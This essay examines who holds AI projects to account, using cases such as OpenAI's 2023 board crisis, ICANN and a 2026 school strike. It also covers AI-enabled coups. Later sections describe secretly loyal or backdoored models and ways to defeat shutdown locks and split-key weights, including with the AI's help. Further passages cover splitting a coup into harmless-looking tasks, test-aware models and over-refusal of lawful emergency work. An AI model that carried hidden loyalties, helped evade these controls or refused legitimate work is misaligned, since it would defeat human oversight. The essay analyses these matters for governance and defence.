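People who demand accountability also disagree about who should impose it. Officials at the World Bank think it is enough to answer to the governments that gave them their powers, but their critics do not. An AI company that answers only to its investors could have the same argument with its critics.

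### Seven kinds of penalty

Grant and Keohane list seven forms of accountability in world politics:

- Hierarchical: superiors discipline or dismiss their subordinates.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another, as member states oversee the World Bank through its executive board.
- Fiscal: whoever provides the money demands reports and can cut the budget.
- Legal: courts decide whether someone broke the rules.
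- Market: investors and customers take their money elsewhere.
- Peer: similar organisations judge one another's work and stop cooperating with those that do it badly.
- Reputational: bad publicity costs someone trust and influence.

They leave elections off the list because there is no global electorate, though they stress that elections are the main way ordinary people affect policy in their own countries.

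The only outside checks that a very powerful state consistently faces are peer and reputational accountability, and it can often ignore both. France, Germany and Russia denied that the American attack on Iraq in 2003 was legitimate, but they could do little to punish the United States for it. Companies are somewhat easier to punish, especially if they sell famous brands to consumers. But Grant and Keohane see little reason for shareholders to object when a company profits by harming outsiders.

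The table applies the seven forms to AI, on the assumption that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage yet.

| Form | One government's project | Rival companies | Consortium of states | Company open to investors worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Yes, below the president | Yes, unless the chief executive controls the board | Yes, below the governing board | Only if investors can replace the directors |
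| Supervisory | Only if Congress gets the facts | Weak, since no American agency can refuse a training run | Strong for the largest member, weak for small ones | Strong for the host government, weak for others |
| Fiscal | Yes, while Congress pays | Weak once a company is profitable | Yes, while the members pay | Weak once the company is profitable |
| Legal | Weak, because secrecy keeps evidence from courts | Yes, in domestic courts | Weak, because treaty organisations usually have immunity | Yes, including lawsuits by shareholders |
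| Market | No | Yes | Very little, with only one seller | Investors can sell, but customers need a rival to switch to |
| Peer | Only from other countries | Yes | Yes, among the members | Only if there are rivals |
| Reputational | Weak while the work is secret | Yes | Yes, if members publish what they know | Yes |

Rival companies keep the most forms of accountability, but several of these, including shareholder lawsuits, mainly protect customers and investors. Bostrom notes that a foreign government could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. But under Delaware law only shareholders can bring such a case, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That rules out a Kenyan farmer, for example, though a Norwegian pension fund could easily qualify.

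Bostrom also argues that an extreme concentration of power is less likely under OGI than under a national project, because the company and the government would each have enough power to resist the other. He adds that a company operates more openly than a project run by a security agency. Both points are reasonable as long as the company and the government disagree, but if they cooperate against everyone else, foreign shareholders with few votes will have trouble stopping them.

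### A project that Congress paid for but did not know about

The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can prevent accountability in a working democracy. It cost about $2 billion, so in theory Congress could control it through the budget. But Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that officials told them very little. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, met the leaders of the House of Representatives, who agreed to get the money approved without explaining to their colleagues what it was for.

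Harry Truman nearly discovered the atomic bomb project on his own while he was a senator. He led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and in 1943 it took an interest in the enormous plant at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. He became vice president in January 1945 but learned nothing more until President Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson and the project's director, General Leslie Groves, gave him a full briefing on 25 April. Less than 15 weeks later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

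A project can depend on many people without being accountable to them. About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but most did not know what they were making, so they could not object to it. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago who did know signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing.

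Legislators can check whether an AGI project follows its rules without learning how to build the model, so oversight is possible even though the project, like the wartime atomic bomb program, would have good reason for secrecy. Congress created a committee to oversee atomic energy in 1946, after the United States had already used the bomb. A national AI project would need a similar committee from the start, with its own technical staff and the right to visit without notice. Its members would also have to be willing to cut the project's budget even if the president called the project essential.

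### A board that could not make a dismissal stick

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. OpenAI had set up the board to put its mission ahead of profit, and investors had no vote.

Investors and staff had other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

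The directors had formal authority without real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. A law firm later concluded that they had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review, so outsiders cannot judge whether the directors had good reasons. The directors had also explained so little at the time that employees had little reason to side with them.

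Altman won because OpenAI could not function without its staff, who could leave for Microsoft, so his victory does not show that boards are useless. If AI had been doing most of the staff's work, their threat to resign would have mattered much less, and the winner might have been whoever the AI obeyed. With control of the AI, the board could have dismissed Altman and carried on, or Altman could have ignored the board without needing 700 signatures. A company that wants its board to keep the power to dismiss its chief executive should therefore decide, before a dispute begins, who can change the instructions of the AI systems that run it.

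### Handing over the internet's naming system

Governments sometimes give up control of a global technology. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the system that turns names such as example.org into the numbers computers use to find each other. The US Commerce Department supervised ICANN by contract and had to approve each change to the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk. Other governments disliked one country having this role.

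In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up the role if the internet's users and operators agreed on a replacement not led by a government or intergovernmental body. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a court refused a request from four American states to stop the transfer. ICANN's new rules gave powers to five groups, which include governments, ordinary users and the organisations that manage internet addresses. These groups can reject a budget or remove directors. They can dismiss the whole board if four of them agree and no more than one objects.

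ICANN faced one of its hardest tests in 2019, when the non-profit that owned the registry for .org agreed to sell it to a private investment firm for more than $1.1 billion. Many charities that used .org addresses objected. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged it to do so. The community's protests may have helped, but ICANN also had reason to worry about an official with legal power over it. It was still subject to American law after Washington gave up its special role.

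This is a hopeful precedent for passing control of an AI project from one government to a wider group. But the United States gave up little in the transfer, because its approval had been largely a formality. ICANN also has power only as long as network operators choose to use its list. If it deleted a country's domain out of spite, they could switch to another list. Nobody could restrain a project with a decisive strategic advantage in this way. A government would therefore give up far more by handing over such a project, and outsiders would have far less protection if the new managers behaved badly.

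### Who answers for Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded.

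The state, the software company and the AI developer have each described the strike differently. According to Airwars, the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians as of June, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps American forces select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

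The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike, but it had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a New York Times report that investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was out of date. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, and one of them asked again in October.

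Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarises these claims, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault lay with the records, the software or the people who approved the target.

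If a person approved the strike, that would settle only who had formal authority. To judge whether the approval was more than a formality, investigators would need to know what the software displayed, when someone had last checked the records, and how long the officer had to look at them. The Pentagon should have most of this evidence. A company whose model runs inside a classified system may be unable to see how the military uses it. Amodei's ignorance could therefore be genuine, but Anthropic would then be unable to check whether a customer keeps to its terms.

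The families of the dead have very few ways to impose a penalty. American law shields the government from most claims that arise abroad or from combat, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Congress could do more by withholding money until the Pentagon publishes its findings. This fits Grant and Keohane's account, in which foreigners can criticise powerful states but seldom punish them.

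### Rulers who need fewer people

Every form of accountability works by taking away something a decision-maker needs, such as staff, money or cooperation. In Grant and Keohane's words, "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves." If governments come to depend less on people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people will have less to withhold from them.

Hierarchical accountability depends on subordinates who report what they see and sometimes refuse orders, and an AI workforce might do neither. Supervisors and rival organisations would struggle to judge the work of a project whose AI was far better than their own. Market accountability disappears if customers have no other supplier. Bad publicity matters less to a ruler who doesn't need votes or volunteers.

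A legislature can use its control over funding to hold a government to account only if the government runs short of money. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years from 1629, partly by extending an old naval levy called ship money to the whole country. He summoned Parliament in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. An AGI project with trillions of dollars in income might never have to ask a legislature for money.

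Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that rules on fair treatment by the state assume a human official made the decision, and that company law lets firms use AI on a large scale without making clear who is responsible for its decisions. Legislators could fix part of this by naming a responsible person for each system. But courts also rely on police and officials to enforce their judgments. If AI replaced those people and obeyed only the government, courts would need another means of enforcement.

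AI could also make accountability easier. An organisation can record every instruction it gives an AI system, and an auditor could use AI to read millions of those records. But audits only help if someone acts on the findings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government system that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

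### AI-enabled coups

People's power to refuse orders matters most when someone tries to seize control of a government. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They describe three risk factors:

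- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally and not to the law.
- Someone who helps to build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty. The systems would appear to serve a government or company while really serving one person, and might pass the loyalty on to later systems that they help to design.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

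Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. If it replaces all 20, there are no human commanders left who could refuse.

Real commanders don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups in Ghana and argued that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. A coup can therefore succeed with little real support if everyone thinks it is succeeding, or collapse after one visible refusal. This makes the 12% unreliable, but it doesn't make loyal AI less dangerous, because AI soldiers would not change sides if the coup seemed to be failing.

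The risk of one leader having sole access to the best AI would be especially high in a single national project, because no one outside the project would have a comparable system. Rival developers would reduce that risk, but if many governments bought the same model, a secret loyalty in that model could compromise all of them. Members of a consortium would have a reason to inspect the AI for loyalty to one another's leaders, but they would need the access and expertise to find it.

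No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace very large numbers of soldiers and officials. But the precautions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend would be useful well before such AI exists. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share information about their strongest systems with several independent overseers. Governments would avoid putting all their military AI under one person's control. These measures are much easier to adopt before a leader is used to an obedient AI workforce.

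### Between an overmighty and a powerless state

Preventing coups by weakening governments would create a different danger. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak cannot protect people from violence or powerful private groups. For a country to stay in the corridor between these outcomes, its society has to gain strength as the state does.

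Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, leaving citizens no room to organise against it. Or companies and other private groups could gain so much from AGI that the government could no longer govern them, and people might stop seeing the point of having a government. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping meaningful human oversight in public agencies, using technologies that protect privacy, and giving citizens new ways to take part in decisions.

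The corridor idea is a good argument against strengthening only one side. If the police get AI that can search every camera in a city, then judges, defence lawyers and journalists need tools and legal rights that let them examine how the police use it. However, nobody can measure the width of the corridor, so a country could leave it without anyone noticing. A useful sign would be whether the government still obeys court rulings that force it to give up something important. If it does, the courts still have real power over it, but if judges never rule against it, they may have stopped trying to restrain it.

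### Shutdown switches and split keys

Some proposals would give several governments physical power over an AI project, so that they could punish a broken promise without going to war. In the consortium plan that MacAskill wrote for Forethought, leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to shutdown switches in the project's data centres. He wants these mainly in case the United States takes over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

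The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project, and a mistake by any founder would stop it too. If each founder has a 1% chance each year of triggering its switch wrongly, the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or 8.6%. If two founders had to act together, the risk would fall to about 0.3%, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But if all nine had to agree, the switches could never stop the United States without its consent, because it would be one of the nine.

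Bostrom's version for OGI sets an explicit threshold. Each of *M* countries gets a cryptographic key, which it uses to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running as long as at least *N* messages arrive, so *M* − *N* + 1 countries would need to stay silent to stop them. With nine countries, that means any six if *N* is 4, or any three if *N* is 7.

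An AI that needs permission to keep running is safer than one that runs until it receives an order to stop. A government that seized a data centre could block a stop signal by cutting the cables, but under Bostrom's scheme this would also block the messages the machines need to run. The drawback is that a cyberattack on enough of the key-holders could shut down the AI. Buterin's plan for AI chips that need weekly signatures has the same advantage and drawback.

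In either scheme, the country that physically holds the machines is best able to remove the lock. Its engineers could replace the parts that check for signatures, perhaps with help from the AI itself, or copy the model to new data centres that have no lock. MacAskill would put half the computing power in other founding countries, which could seize it, but the half in the United States might be enough. A lock may therefore only delay that country, and the others would need a plan for using the time.

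The signatories could test the lock by giving a team of specialists full control of a working data centre, stopping the messages, and measuring how long the team took to get the machines running again. They would need to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because a lock that resists human engineers for a year might resist a much better AI for only a day. Inspectors would also have to account for the project's chips, in case it had an unlocked data centre elsewhere.

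It is harder to test whether governments would use their power. After a few years, a shutdown might also stop the hospitals, banks and factories of the countries that ordered it. A yearly drill in which the key-holders actually stopped the data centres for a few hours would show whether their systems could cope. If governments kept postponing the drill because it was too expensive, the host country could reasonably conclude that they would never order a real shutdown.

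### Divided weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. The draft treaty attached to his plan mentions neither this encryption scheme nor the shutdown switches, so the founders would have to add both.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret like this using simple geometry. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis. Three countries each get one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one country alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through its point. A scheme that requires six countries to cooperate uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Because the weights are enormous, the founders would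 probably encrypt them with a short key and divide the key instead.

This protects a stored model well. A spy who steals five parts of the key gets nothing, and a government that raids a warehouse finds only scrambled data. But ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once six founders have approved its use, a readable copy exists inside data centres, half of them in the United States. Special chips can keep the weights scrambled everywhere except inside the processor, but then everyone has to trust whoever designed and made the processor.

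The host government or the chip-maker could therefore defeat the safeguard of dividing the weights. The founders could test it by giving a team physical access to a running data centre and offering a large reward for copying the weights. They could also have each country inspect a random sample of the chips. Even if the weights stayed secret, a host government that seized the data centre could use the model for as long as it could keep the machines running. Dividing the weights is therefore much more useful when the founders also have a lock that can stop the machines.

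### AI that refuses

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused to help with a coup, developers could train the AI to refuse too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the constitution that sets Claude's values. It tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

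Claude would have to judge which requests are illegitimate. The constitution directs it to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. But an AI often has to rely on what users tell it. If a president orders an AI to plan the arrest of 50 legislators and says a court has approved the arrests, the AI may have no way to check. Someone could also split the plan into small tasks that each look harmless, such as listing addresses or scheduling police shifts.

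Anthropic could remove the rule by training a new version of Claude without it. The constitution asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because Claude's values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed. Claude may refuse a task, but it should not deceive its developers or sabotage their attempts to correct it. If it has strong evidence that someone is retraining it without authority, it should stop helping but still not resist. This is sensible for a model whose values might be wrong, but the final protection then depends on the people and procedures that control training.

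Others could get around the rule as well. Someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a government could ask for a specialised model with different rules or buy one from another company. Anyone relying on this safeguard would therefore need to know which model a government's agencies were running.

Copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice. Suppose AI fills all 20 posts in the earlier example, and each model has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to help. If every post uses the same model, the coup has a 10% chance of getting all the help it needs. If four unrelated models share the posts, the chance that all four agree is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 0.01%. Any flaws the models share would make the benefit smaller, but the benefit is still a good reason for a government to buy AI from several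 developers.

Outside testers could check the refusals by running many realistic simulations, some in which an official is trying to seize power and others in which she is using lawful emergency powers. They would count how often the AI helped with a coup and how often it obstructed a legitimate government. The second error is dangerous too, because an AI that refused to help evacuate people during a flood could leave the state powerless when they most needed it. The testers would have to disguise their simulations well, since recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

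A secret loyalty might appear only when one specific person gives an order, so ordinary tests could miss it. To find one, investigators would need the training data, records of who changed the model, and proof that the version in use is the one they examined. A developer could require at least two people from different teams to approve every change to a model's values, and send a copy of the change records to an outside body that the chief executive cannot dismiss.
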